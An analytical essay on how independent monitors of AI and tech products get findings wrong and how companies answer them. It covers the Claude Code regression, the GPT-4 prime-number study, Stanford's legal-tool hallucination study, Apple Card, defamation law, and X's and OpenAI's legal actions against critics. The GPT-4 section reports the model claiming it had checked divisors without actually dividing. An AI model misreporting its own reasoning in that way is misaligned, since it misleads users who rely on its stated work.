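Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chip company AMD, produced much better evidence. On 2 April she published an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files, which showed the tool reasoning less and editing code before it had researched the problem. Anthropic's Boris Cherny thanked her but disputed her main conclusion, and attributed what users were seeing to changes in default settings. The bug was still active at that point. InfoQ (2026) notes that Anthropic's later account doesn't confirm everything in her report, though the symptoms match closely. For example, she dated the decline from February, before any of the three changes. The programmer Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints reflected real problems in the software around the models, not in the models themselves.

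A company's denial is therefore weak evidence that a finding is false. But Anthropic's admission doesn't vindicate BridgeMind, whose numbers would have been just as misleading if Claude Code had been badly broken.

### How findings go wrong, and who is harmed

Suppose a charity reports that a homework chatbot gave dangerous advice in 30 of 100 conversations. The software that scored the conversations may have mistaken refusals for advice, and the true number may be three. The company would then lose customers who had no reason to leave, and some of them may move to a chatbot that is actually dangerous.

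The monitor's count may also be right but its explanation wrong. If the charity announces that the company removed a safeguard to save money, when in fact an update broke it, the accusation harms whoever ran the safety team most. A large company can respond in the press, but one of its managers usually can't, and may find it hard to get another job.

The charity may also have tested the wrong product, such as the developer's raw model when pupils use an app with extra filters. This mistake has become easy to make. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its software screened every prompt, and in Anthropic's own apps the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered flagged prompts. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, explains that Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log, not in the answer. A tester who didn't search the logs would have credited Fable 5 with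 Opus 4.8's answers. The article's chart puts the rate of these switches at 100% on one benchmark, ProgramBench.

A headline can misreport a fair result. If the charity chose its 100 conversations because they were difficult, the headline "chatbot endangers 30% of teenagers" is false even though every number in the report is correct. Parents are harmed most, because they will make decisions based on the headline.

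Finally, the two sides may disagree about the standard. The charity counts any dieting advice to a 16-year-old as dangerous, while the company follows medical guidance that permits some. Recounting won't settle this, because neither side has miscounted. The charity can publish its definition and show how the total changes under the company's. Doing the same would have cleared up much of the confusion over the differing estimates of Grok's images.

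Any of these mistakes also harms other monitors. A company that has caught one charity in an error can remind journalists of it when another charity publishes an accurate report.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a very accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms if real failures are rare enough. Suppose a monitor collects 100,000 posts about a chatbot, of which 400 show real failures. Its classifier catches 90% of the real failures and wrongly flags 0.5% of the other posts. It would then flag 360 real failures and 498 other posts, so more than half of the flagged posts would be false alarms.

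| | Posts showing a real failure | Other posts |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 400 | 99,600 |
| Flagged | 360 | 498 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 99,102 |

The classifier flags 858 posts, but only 360 of them (42%) show a real failure. A monitor that reported "858 failures" would be wrong about most of them. The mistake is easy to make because a 0.5% error rate sounds tiny, but that rate applies to the posts without a failure, which outnumber the real failures 249 to 1.

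False alarms also hide improvement. If the company's repairs cut its chatbot's real failures from 400 to 40, the classifier catches 36 of them and still flags about 500 harmless posts. The monitor's total drops by 38%, from 858 to 536, although real failures have fallen by 90%. The company would have good reason to complain, and the share of flagged posts that were harmless would grow as its product improved.

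The remedy is to have people read what the classifier flags. Suppose readers keep 95% of the real failures and throw out 90% of the false alarms. That leaves 342 real failures and about 50 false alarms, so 87% of the published cases are right. If the monitor can't read all 858, it can read 200 at random and publish the share that are real alongside the total. It should still read every case in which it names a person.

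### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, released that July. They asked each version whether each of 500 numbers was prime and told it to think step by step. Accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Within days, Confino (2023) reported the result in Fortune under a headline about ChatGPT's collapse on "a simple math problem".

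All 500 numbers in the original test were prime. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, noticed this and repeated the test with 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. They reported in Normal Tech's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the March version of GPT-4 almost always answered that a number was prime, while the June version almost always answered that it was composite. A model that calls every number prime scores 100% on a list of primes without doing any mathematics. In one transcript, the March version listed all the divisors it needed to check and then, without dividing by any of them, stated that none worked.

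Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but that nothing in the study showed a loss of capability. A model's capabilities come mostly from its long and expensive initial training. Its behaviour, meaning what it does with a given prompt, also depends on later, cheaper training that companies repeat often. They had the same objection to the study's programming test, in which the share of GPT-4's answers that ran successfully fell from 52% to 10%. The June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, and the researchers ran the answers without removing them.

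Chen and colleagues then revised their paper, and by October 2023 it contained better versions of both tests.

| Test of GPT-4 | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Primes only (first version) | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Primes and composites (revised) | 84% | 51% |
| Code exactly as the model wrote it | 52% | 10% |
| Code with the extra text removed (revised) | 52% | 70% |

The programming result reversed, since the June model wrote correct code more often than the March one. The prime number result shrank. If the March version still got 97.6% of the primes right, it must have got about 70% of the composites right to average 84%, which is far better than calling everything prime. The revised test drew its composites at random, so many were even and easy to recognise, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor had removed every number with a factor below 30. Their criticism of the original test was correct,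 but their conclusion that all the versions were equally awful seems to hold only for composites without small factors.

The revised paper also gave more weight to another explanation, that GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions. Some of the evidence for this is fragile too. GPT-4's success rate at following an instruction to answer yes or no in square brackets fell from 99.5% to 0.5%, largely because the June version used the brackets but capitalized the first letter of the answer. That would break a program expecting lower case, but few people would call it a decline in intelligence.

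The study did OpenAI some harm, because many users already believed that the company was secretly weakening GPT-4 to cut costs. Zaharia confirmed that the researchers were not suggesting this. None of the criticism undermined their practical advice that businesses relying on such a model should keep testing it. In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) listed three general sources of error in tests of language models. The result may depend on the wording of the prompt, the test may not measure what its name suggests, or the model may have seen the answers during training. The list of primes is a clear example of the second.

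### The legal research tools

In May 2024 researchers at Stanford published a study of AI tools that answer lawyers' questions by searching a legal database. LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and an executive at Thomson Reuters had said that searching trusted documents reduced hallucinations, or invented information, "to nearly zero". The study found that both companies' tools hallucinated on more than 17% of questions.

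The researchers had tested Lexis+ AI, LexisNexis's general research tool, against Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters product that searches only a collection of guides, checklists and templates. They had not tested AI-Assisted Research in Westlaw, a closer equivalent that Thomson Reuters also sold. LawNext (2024), a legal technology news site, reported the criticism that followed. The executive's "nearly zero" remark, which the study quoted twice, was about the Westlaw product. In one of the study's most striking examples, Ask Practical Law AI accepted a question's false premise that Justice Ginsburg had dissented from the ruling that legalised same-sex marriage. The Westlaw product corrected the mistake when a law firm's head of knowledge services asked it the same question.

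The researchers had disclosed that Practical Law was a more limited product, and said they had asked Thomson Reuters three times for access to the Westlaw tool without success. The company gave them access shortly after the study came out. A company that refuses access has little right to complain that a monitor left out its best product, but it can still object if readers think the monitor tested that product.

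About a week later, the researchers published a revised study that included the right product, Westlaw's tool. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) found that it hallucinated on 33% of questions, compared with 17% for Lexis+ AI. Its rate was also higher than that of Practical Law, the wrong product tested in the first version. Westlaw's tool was accurate on 42% of questions, well below Lexis+ AI's 65% but far above Practical Law's 18%. Thomson Reuters had been right that the first comparison was unfair, but only the accuracy figures in the first version had made its technology look worse than it was.

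The researchers suggested that Westlaw hallucinated more partly because it wrote more. According to LawNext, its answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, which left more room for at least one error. By a rough calculation, if Lexis+ AI wrote 350-word answers and made errors at the same rate per word, about 26% of its answers would contain one. Length would then account for a little over half of the gap between Lexis+ AI's 17% and Westlaw's 33%.

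LexisNexis objected to the study's definition of hallucination, which covered any answer that was incorrect or cited a source that didn't support it. LexisNexis had promised only that its linked citations were to real documents. The study's finding and that promise can both be true. Lexis+ AI described an abortion standard as current law although the Supreme Court had overruled it in 2022, and an answer like that can still cite a real case. The study's definition is more useful to a lawyer, who needs the law to be correct as well as the case to exist. But anyone who wrote that Lexis+ AI "invents cases 17% of the time" would be misreporting the study.

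The researchers also ran their tests before LexisNexis released a new version of its tool in late April 2024. People were still citing the study two years later. For example, LLRX's *Hallucinations by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) cited it in April 2026, though it warned readers how old the study was.

### Apple Card

On 7 November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that Apple Card, a credit card from Apple and the bank Goldman Sachs, was a "sexist program" that had given him a credit limit 20 times his wife's. They filed joint tax returns, and her credit score was higher than his. Fortune (2019) reported that others described similar experiences, including Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, whose limit was ten times his wife's. By 9 November New York's financial regulator had opened an investigation.

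Sixteen months later, in its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), the New York State Department of Financial Services said it had found no unlawful discrimination. In the bank's data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants, men and women with equivalent credit histories had similar results. The bank could also explain its decision about every person who had complained to the department. Lenders judge each person's own record, although many couples believed that sharing their finances entitled them to equal credit limits. Spouses' records could differ if, for example, one was named on the mortgage and had several credit cards while the other had a single card.

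The 20-fold gap Hansson reported was real, but it was a mistake to infer its cause from a handful of couples. A husband whose wife received the higher limit had no reason to join an angry discussion about sexism, so nobody could tell from the Twitter replies which spouse usually received the higher limit. Only the bank and its regulators could see the applications needed to check.

The regulator's conclusion is also narrower than "women were treated equally." Its main method, regression analysis, compares men and women with similar incomes, debts, credit scores and so on. Suppose that couples usually put the mortgage in the husband's name, and that paying a mortgage on time raises a person's limit. A lender that applied its rules consistently would then give husbands higher limits on average, but the analysis would find no difference between a man and a woman who both had mortgages. The department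 wrote that unequal access to credit was a systemic problem and that its findings didn't prove otherwise.

The accusation still did some good. Within days, the bank raised both wives' limits and dropped a rule that made customers wait six months before appealing. Apple Card's website added an explanation of how the bank reached its decisions. The regulator criticised the card's customer service and lack of transparency. Hansson had complained about this too, because the staff he spoke to could not explain the difference in limits. A federal regulator's later consent order with Goldman Sachs over the card (CFPB, 2024) dealt with matters such as customers' disputes over transactions, not sex bias.

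### Defamation and disparagement

An American company can bring two main claims over a false finding. Defamation covers false statements that harm its reputation, such as "the company knew its chatbot was harming children and hid the evidence". Product disparagement, also called injurious falsehood or trade libel, covers false statements about the quality of what it sells, such as "the chatbot gives dangerous advice in 30% of conversations". To win a disparagement claim, the company normally has to prove that the statement cost it money, which is difficult when sales rise and fall for many reasons.

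A true statement is neither defamatory nor disparaging, however much damage it does. When the subject is of public concern, American courts generally make the company suing prove the statement was false. Pure opinion is also protected, though putting "in our opinion" in front of a factual claim doesn't make it an opinion.

The company must also show that the monitor was at fault. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) the US Supreme Court ruled that public officials can win a defamation case only if they prove "actual malice", and it later extended the rule to public figures. Actual malice means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, which in practice means publishing despite serious doubts. It does not require spite. A court would probably treat OpenAI or Meta as a public figure in a dispute about the safety of its chatbot. A little-known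 start-up, or an engineer named by a monitor, might have to prove only carelessness.

The Supreme Court considered a case about a product review in *Bose v. Consumers Union* (1984). In 1970 the magazine Consumer Reports had reviewed a Bose loudspeaker and told readers that the sound of individual instruments tended to wander "about the room". The engineer who tested it had heard the sound move along the wall between the two speakers. The trial judge found the sentence false. He didn't believe the engineer's claim that "about the room" meant along the wall, and concluded that such an intelligent man must have known the sentence was untrue. Bose won about $115,000 in damages.

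The Supreme Court sided with the magazine, which had spent more than a decade defending one sentence. The engineer had chosen inaccurate words for an experience that was hard to describe, and the trial judge's disbelief in his later explanation didn't prove that he had known they were inaccurate when he wrote them. The court also ruled that appeal judges must examine the evidence of actual malice themselves and not simply defer to the trial judge. It assumed, without deciding, that the actual malice rule has to apply to product disparagement.

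Under this standard, BridgeMind would almost certainly be safe if it failed to notice that comparing six tasks with thirty was unfair. It would be at greater risk if it repeated the claim after reading Calcraft's criticism, because it would know what was wrong with the comparison.

Testers can lose this protection if they seem to have arranged the result. In 1988 Consumer Reports rated the Suzuki Samurai, a small off-road car, "not acceptable" because it tipped up during a sharp turn. Suzuki sued and produced evidence that the testers had changed the course after the car completed the original one without tipping. A federal appeals court ruled that a jury could find actual malice, and the parties settled in 2004 with no payment. Chatbot testers face the same temptation when they try many prompts to get a dangerous answer. They can legitimately try 50 prompts until one produces such an answer,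 but their report has to disclose the 49 that didn't.

### Careless statements

American and English courts allow claims for careless statements that cause financial loss, and someone suing a monitor on this basis would not have to prove what it knew. But the rules were designed for accountants, surveyors and other advisers, and they mostly protect people who relied on the advice.

Section 552 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* covers someone who supplies false information to guide others in their business, either in the course of work or in a transaction in which the supplier has a financial interest. A careless supplier is liable to members of the limited group they meant to guide who lost money by relying on the information. A charity that publishes a free report for everyone has no such group in mind, and a parent who uses the report to choose an app isn't conducting business. The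 company the report criticises has an even weaker claim, because it lost money through other people's reliance on the report rather than its own.

The English rule on liability for careless advice comes from *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963). An advertising agency wanted to know whether a client could pay its bills, and the client's bank, Heller, gave a favourable reference free of charge. The client collapsed and the agency lost about £17,000. The House of Lords ruled that someone who takes on responsibility for giving careful advice can be liable for careless words, even without a contract or a fee. The agency still lost its case because the bank had stated that it gave the reference "without responsibility". In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), the same court ruled that a company's auditors owed no duty to investors who used its published accounts to decide whether to buy shares. Since paid auditors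 owe no duty to general readers, an unpaid charity is unlikely to owe them one either.

A monitor comes closer to liability when it advises someone individually. Suppose a school asks a charity which of two tutoring systems to buy, says it will follow the answer, and then wastes £50,000 on the worse one because the charity mixed up the results. The charity might be liable even though it charged no fee. Courts have also occasionally sided with the subject of a careless statement, as in *Spring v Guardian Assurance* (1994), in which the House of Lords allowed a man to sue his former employer over a careless job reference. But the employer owed him a duty because of their relationship, and a charity has no comparable relationship with the company it tests.

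### Less protection outside the United States

English defamation law is harder on monitors than US law, mainly because the publisher has to prove that a statement was true. If a charity reported that a developer knew about a fault in March, in England the charity would have to prove it, perhaps without access to any internal documents. In the United States, the developer would normally have to prove that it didn't know.

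Under the Defamation Act 2013, a business can sue for defamation only if the statement has caused, or is likely to cause, serious financial loss. A monitor also has a defence if it reasonably believed that publishing the statement was in the public interest. Courts look at what it did to check its facts and whether it asked the company for a response. Peer-reviewed articles in academic journals have separate protection unless their authors acted with malice. If a false statement is only about a product, the company would usually sue for malicious falsehood and have to prove that the statement was false and made with malice. English law is therefore much closer to American law when a monitor wrongly says that a chatbot failed a test than when it wrongly says that the company lied about the chatbot.

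The EU has no single defamation law, so a monitor's legal position varies by country. German courts give product testers wide freedom if their work is neutral, competent and objective, but they can also order a tester to stop repeating a false statement, even one made in good faith. In 2013 Stiftung Warentest, Germany's best-known consumer testing organisation, gave a Ritter Sport chocolate bar its lowest grade. It argued that the vanilla flavouring was labelled as natural but came from a chemical process. The courts in Munich found that it had not shown this and barred it from repeating the claim. Such an order doesn't bankrupt the tester, and it corrects the public record faster than a trial about the tester's state of mind.

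### Whether monitors should pay for their mistakes

The case for stricter liability is that a false finding can cost a company millions, and a careless but honest monitor currently pays none of it. The monitor is also best able to prevent the mistake. BridgeMind could have compared its two lists of tasks in minutes, and Chen and colleagues could have added some composite numbers to their first test. It isn't obvious why monitors should be treated differently from carmakers, who pay for the damage their faulty cars cause.

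A car maker pays for its bad cars but also earns money from its good ones, whereas most of the benefit of a monitor's accurate report goes to other people. Suppose a charity is 90% sure that a chatbot is dangerous. If it is right, publishing will prevent $1 million of harm to users, and if it is wrong, the company will lose $500,000. The expected benefit to users is $900,000 and the expected loss to the company is $50,000, so the charity ought to publish. But the charity itself gains perhaps $20,000 in donations. If it had to pay for its errors, publishing would leave it with an expected net loss of $30,000, and a cautious charity would withhold the report.

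Even under a rule that penalises only carelessness, a monitoring charity would still have to pay lawyers to show that it had been careful. A company can also sue over an accurate report, as monitors know from cases such as X's lawsuits against CCDH and Media Matters. Small charities would probably give up monitoring first, whatever the quality of their work.

Companies can also rebut false claims more easily than most victims of false statements, because they hold the data. Thomson Reuters could answer the Stanford study by giving the researchers access to Westlaw, and Goldman Sachs could show the regulator its applications. The actual malice standard therefore seems about right for claims about products, provided that monitors correct their mistakes quickly. The argument is much weaker for claims about individuals. An engineer whom a charity wrongly accuses of hiding test results has no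 data to release and no press office, so it is fair to expect the charity to check that accusation far more carefully than a percentage about a product.

### What a correction contains

A correction should repeat the original claim, explain what was wrong with it, and give the right figure if there is one. It should also say which findings still stand, since a reader told only that "errors have come to light" can't tell whether to ignore one number or the whole report. The monitor should date the correction and keep the original report available with the correction at the top, so that anyone who cited it can see what changed. It should also credit whoever found the mistake, because that encourages others to look.

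The Stanford researchers did some of this well. They tested the missing product, Westlaw's tool, within about a week, and a footnote in the revised paper gives its date and mentions the new evaluation. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024), the university's announcement, also ends with a dated note that it now covers a third tool. But the note omits that critics had called the original comparison unfair and that the Westlaw tool was the closer match for Lexis+ AI. The announcement also gives Westlaw's hallucination rate as more than 34%, while the paper gives 33%. The difference hardly matters, but a monitor that revises a report should check that the numbers match on every page it has published.

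For the BridgeBench claim, a full correction could have been quite short:

"On 12 April we wrote that Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%, and that this proved Anthropic had weakened it. The first figure came from six tasks and the second from thirty, so they are not comparable. On the six tasks in both tests, its score fell from 87.6% to 85.4%, a drop that could be chance. We withdraw the claim that the model got worse. The 68.3% result on thirty tasks stands. Paul Calcraft pointed out the mistake."

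The monitor should send the correction to the company and to every journalist who covered the original finding. If it needs time to repeat the tests, it can immediately mark the finding as disputed and give a date for the new results. If it can't establish whether the finding is true, it should report only what it observed. For Hansson, that would have meant posting that the bank gave one couple very different credit limits, that nobody at the bank could tell them why, and that two people's experience can't show how the bank treats women in general.

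## Who holds the monitor to account, and when that becomes retaliation

Nobody could have forced BridgeMind to correct its claim about Claude. A monitor can ignore its critics and keep publishing. Companies often resent this freedom. Some respond with better evidence, others with lawsuits or demands for internal documents. The US government has gone further and tried to keep some researchers out of the country.

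### Who can demand an explanation

A monitor's funders come closest to being a forum in Bovens's sense. A foundation can ask a charity why it tested one chatbot and not another, and can refuse the next grant. But funders often share the charity's assumptions, and few can judge how good its classifier was. A funder that starts to choose the findings also threatens the charity's independence.

The people a monitor claims to protect have much less control over it. Teenagers did not choose CCDH to test chatbots on their behalf, and they cannot dismiss it for testing the wrong thing. A charity can partly make up for this by explaining how it sets its priorities and giving parents and young people seats on its board.

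A monitor's mistakes harm the company it accuses, so the monitor owes that company the evidence and a chance to reply before publication, but not a say in the conclusion. Other researchers are the best judges of the method and can repeat the tests, but the only penalty they can impose is damage to the monitor's reputation. Charity regulators look mainly at money and management, and would rarely ask whether a sample of 100 conversations was large enough.

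Courts can order a monitor to hand over documents and pay damages. They are the most powerful forum, but they consider only the complaint somebody brings, and legal costs can use up a monitor's money even if it wins.

### The charge that campaigners are unaccountable

X made this charge when it sued CCDH in 2023. *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's decision dismissing the case, sets out X's allegations. X called CCDH an activist organisation "masquerading" as a research agency and said that unknown supporters and funders had directed its work. It accused CCDH of selecting data to drive opinions it disliked off the platform. X also said that at least eight advertisers stopped spending immediately after seeing CCDH's publications and at least five more shelved planned campaigns, costing X tens of millions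 of dollars.

If all that was true, a small unelected group had cut a company's income and influenced what millions of people could read, and the company had nowhere to appeal.

The usual reply is that CCDH had no power over the advertisers, who could read its reports, ask X for its side and keep spending. Voters need to be able to remove officials who can tax or imprison them, but a newspaper doesn't need to be elected to criticise a bank. A group that can only persuade should be accountable in ways that help its audience decide whether to believe it. It should publish its methods, make its tests easy to repeat, and correct its mistakes in public.

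This reply is right in principle, but it assumes somebody can check the work. In November 2022 Elon Musk said that hate speech on Twitter, as X was then called, had fallen. CCDH replied that it had risen, using data from Brandwatch, a commercial service that analyses social media. Few readers could repeat the analysis without a subscription. A company that holds all the posts, as Twitter did, can publish its own count with a definition that others can examine, which is a better remedy than a lawsuit.

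Anonymous donors are a harder problem because readers need to know whether a rival company is paying for a critical report, but donors who are named can become targets. X also sued the European Climate Foundation, which it accused of giving CCDH a Brandwatch login, and planned to add CCDH's unknown funders as defendants once it had their names. A reasonable compromise is for a monitor to name its large institutional donors, disclose any donor with a stake in a competitor, and keep small donors private.

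A monitor should also answer to more people as its influence grows. If a school district allows only chatbots that carry a charity's badge, the charity can keep a chatbot out of those schools rather than just persuade people not to use it. It then needs a complaints procedure that lets companies contest a refusal before someone who was not involved in the decision.

### How to recognise retaliation

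Retaliation means using legal or official power to punish a monitor for criticism or to deter it from criticising again. Motives are hard to prove, so it helps to ask whether the action contests the accuracy of the finding, whether it is proportionate to the harm, and whether the company would have done the same if the finding had been favourable.

Thomson Reuters did well on all three when it objected to Stanford's study of legal research tools. It complained about accuracy, and the remedy required only some extra testing by the researchers.

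A complaint against a monitor can be legitimate even if it doesn't dispute the monitor's accuracy. If a charity broke into a developer's servers and published customers' private conversations, the developer could fairly sue even if every word was genuine. A claim of inaccuracy doesn't prove good faith either, since anyone can allege that a report is false.

Whether a company's response is proportionate depends on what it demands and whether a milder response would have worked. A start-up that loses £200,000 because of a charity's false statistic can reasonably ask for a correction and, if the charity refuses, sue for its loss. It would be much harder to justify suing every member of the charity's staff. The company's size doesn't determine whether its response is proportionate. The judge in the CCDH case noted the "David and Goliath dynamic", but said the law lets big companies with a sound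 claim sue small non-profits.

Whether a company applies the same objection to favourable findings is a better sign of retaliation than whether it would have complained about favourable findings at all. The broader test would count every defamation suit as retaliation, because nobody sues over praise. A company that objects to how a monitor collected data should enforce the same rule against researchers who collect data that way and reach flattering conclusions, and one that objects to a test should not advertise its own good results on it.

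### X and the Center for Countering Digital Hate

In February 2023 CCDH published a report estimating that ten accounts Twitter had banned and Musk had restored would earn the company up to $19 million a year in advertising. CCDH had collected the accounts' posts with SNScrape, a program that automatically copies posts through Twitter's search function. Twitter's terms of service prohibited such scraping without the company's consent.

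X sued for breach of those terms and over the Brandwatch login. It repeatedly called CCDH's reports misleading but did not sue for defamation, so it did not have to prove that they were false.

CCDH relied on a Californian law against "SLAPPs", or strategic lawsuits against public participation. It lets a defendant ask a court to throw out a claim that arises from speech on a public issue, and the claimant must then show early on that it will probably win. X replied that its case was about data, not speech. Judge Charles Breyer disagreed, partly because he counted collecting data for a report as newsgathering, which the law also protects.

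X's claim for breach of contract failed because of the damages it sought. X wanted compensation for lost advertising, but the advertisers had left because of what CCDH wrote, not because CCDH had scraped posts. X's lawyers conceded that X had claimed no loss that would have occurred if CCDH had scraped the posts and thrown them away. Damages for breach of contract must also be foreseeable when the parties make the contract. CCDH accepted the terms in 2019 and could not have foreseen that Musk would buy Twitter three years later and restore banned accounts.

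Breyer dismissed the whole case in March 2024 and wrote that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech." He also quoted a brief in which the American Civil Liberties Union observed that there would have been no damages and no lawsuit if CCDH had praised X. X had therefore sued a non-profit for tens of millions of dollars over the effect of a finding, while avoiding any test of its accuracy.

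X's complaint that outsiders had used someone else's login to reach data it licenses for money was more reasonable than the rest of its case. X said that investigating this had cost it more than $5,000, and a lawsuit for that sum would have looked much less like retaliation.

X appealed. *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* (Atkins, 2026) reported that the appeal judges seemed sceptical at a hearing on 30 September 2026. One questioned X's claim for contract damages, and another doubted that the non-profits could be liable for publishing true information. No ruling had been reported by early December, more than three years after X first sued.

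### X and Media Matters

X's dispute with Media Matters for America, a left-leaning media watchdog, is harder to judge because X contests the finding. In November 2023 Media Matters reported that advertisements for Apple, IBM, Oracle and other brands had appeared beside pro-Nazi posts on X. Musk threatened a "thermonuclear lawsuit", and X sued in Texas within days. JNS's *Judge orders X to share deleted antisemitic posts with Media Matters* summarises X's claim that the group deliberately manufactured the pairings and presented them as what ordinary users see. According to X's complaint, the group used an account that followed only extremists and large advertisers, and refreshed the feed until posts from both appeared together.

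X and Media Matters have a real dispute about accuracy. A genuine screenshot can still mislead people about how often something happens, as can one dangerous chatbot answer if the tester doesn't mention that the other 49 were safe. Media Matters' method was adequate for showing that X's safeguards could fail, but X had a fair complaint if the report led readers to think that such pairings were common.

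The Texas court has ordered both sides to produce evidence. *Judge Orders Media Matters To Give X Its Employee Lists* (Brewer, 2026) reports that in April the court ordered the group to hand over those lists and information about its editorial process. In July the court ordered X to hand over deleted posts from the accounts in the report and related internal communications by the end of August. Media Matters hoped this material would show that X knew, or should have known, what those accounts were posting.

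X's conduct looks much less proportionate. X and its foreign subsidiaries also sued over the same report in Ireland and Singapore. Irish law, like English law, would require Media Matters to prove its report true. X's own terms of service had said that disputes belonged in San Francisco courts, according to MediaPost's *Media Matters Must Face Musk Suit In Ireland, Court Rules*. Media Matters asked a Californian court to enforce that clause and won an order that stopped the foreign cases.

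In December 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that is also considering the CCDH case, lifted the order. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, explains that Media Matters had litigated in Ireland for more than a year before it invoked the clause. The judges thought this was too long, so their ruling doesn't mean they found the foreign suits fair. Bloomberg Law's *X Can Proceed With International Lawsuits Against Media Matters* (2025) adds that Media Matters said it had spent millions of dollars on the fight. One trial could establish whether the report was misleading. Further suits in other countries add much expense and little information, which makes a partly legitimate complaint look like an attempt to exhaust Media Matters.

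Media Matters also faced an investigation by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency. Techdirt's *Federal Judge Delivers Judicial Smackdown To FTC’s Politically Motivated Attack* (2025) describes an August 2025 ruling that temporarily blocked the investigation. Judge Sparkle Sooknanan found that it was motivated by "retaliatory animus" rather than a legitimate concern about competition. A monitor that angers a powerful company may have to defend itself against the government as well.

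### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed several non-profits that had criticised it, including Encode and the Midas Project. A subpoena is a legal demand for documents or testimony, and it can be sent to people or groups who are not part of the case. OpenAI issued these in a lawsuit brought against it by Elon Musk, one of its co-founders.

Encode had filed a brief that supported some of Musk's arguments. *OpenAI #15*, a post by the blogger thezvi, who is highly critical of OpenAI's conduct, quotes a news report that the subpoena asked about any role Musk had in founding Encode and any communications with him or with Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Nathan Calvin of Encode said no documents on these subjects existed. Calvin learned of the subpoena when a sheriff's deputy delivered it at dinner time. He also said it demanded private messages about SB 53, which Encode was then promoting.

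OpenAI denied that it was trying to intimidate anyone. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said that OpenAI wanted to find out whether critics had conflicts of interest or ties to its competitors, and that having a sheriff's deputy deliver a subpoena was standard procedure.

OpenAI's subpoena didn't contest any finding, but it didn't need to. It is better judged by whether the documents would help settle something in the lawsuit. Encode had chosen to take a side in the case, so OpenAI could reasonably ask whether Musk was paying for its work. It is much harder to see why OpenAI needed Encode's messages about a state law to answer that question.

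Encode's brief also can't explain the subpoena to the Midas Project. Tyler Johnston, its founder, said OpenAI wanted a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public with whom the group had discussed OpenAI's restructuring plans. Such a list would reveal little about Musk's money, but it could frighten the group's sources. *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics* quotes Johnston as saying that the group had never spoken to Musk or taken his money, and would have told OpenAI so if asked. OpenAI might not have believed a bare denial, but it could have started with a narrow request for financial records.

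OpenAI would probably not have investigated the finances of a group that praised its restructuring. Targeting a critic is weaker evidence of retaliation here than usual, because a company looking for secret payments from an opponent will naturally look among its critics. The subpoena's demand for the Midas Project's contacts is stronger evidence. But the subpoena can't have been a response to the group's accusation that OpenAI had broken SB 53, which came months later.

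Johnston said that insurers then refused to cover the Midas Project because of the news coverage. A group without insurance may have to stop publishing, since it would have to pay for any later lawsuit itself. OpenAI may not have intended this, but a company that sends a broad subpoena to a tiny organisation should expect effects beyond a few days of lost staff time.

### Visas and the accusation of censorship

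Some American conservatives have accused researchers who study online platforms of helping governments censor people. The accusation would be serious if true, because a government must not use a university or charity to silence critics it could not legally silence itself.

Researchers at the Election Integrity Partnership, a project in which Stanford University took part, sometimes recommended that platforms act on particular posts. Jill Hines, a campaigner against Covid restrictions, claimed in a lawsuit that this had led Facebook to suppress her posts. The Fifth Circuit ruled against her in November 2026. Agents of Influence's *Happy Thanksgiving! We beat Stephen Miller in court*, a newsletter by one of the defendants, quotes the decision, in which the judges noted that the evidence exchanged in the case revealed no communication about Hines between the project and Facebook. The defendant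 says the suit lasted three and a half years and generated millions of dollars in legal fees.

The Trump administration has used immigration law to make a similar accusation. In May 2025 it announced a visa policy aimed at foreigners it held responsible for censoring Americans. In December it imposed sanctions on five Europeans: Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner; Imran Ahmed, who runs CCDH; Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index; and Josephine Ballon and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg of HateAid, a German charity that supports victims of online abuse. Ahmed faced deportation because he is a US permanent resident.

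The government's stated purpose was to protect Americans' speech from foreign coercion. Law360's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio et al* (2026), a summary of the resulting lawsuit, reports that the government describes its targets as foreigners who help other governments censor Americans and American technology companies. Breton fits this argument best, because he had used public office to press platforms over their content. HateAid is a harder case. It is a charity, but German regulators have made it a "trusted flagger" under the EU's Digital Services Act, so platforms must give priority to its reports of illegal content. PolitiFact reported after a hearing in May 2026 that lawyers for the coalition, a group of academics, journalists and charities, denied that the five had been working for foreign governments.

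Chief Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia suspended the policy on 14 July 2026 in *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026). Tagliasacchi and Snyder, who had both been legal externs at the institute that represents the coalition, explain the reasoning in *Trump Cannot Use Immigration Law to Silence Technology Researchers* (2026). Boasberg accepted that the government may have a legitimate interest in excluding foreign officials who censor speech in the United States. But officials were also applying the policy to private researchers and campaigners, and only to those who wanted platforms to moderate more, not to those who studied the same platforms and concluded that they should moderate less.

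The question about favourable findings also arises in law. American courts use the term viewpoint discrimination for a rule that treats speakers differently because of their views, and the First Amendment almost never permits it. According to the legal blog Internet Cases, Boasberg thought the policy's unconstitutional uses substantially outweighed its legitimate ones. A rule limited to people who had used official power against American speakers would have been much easier to defend.

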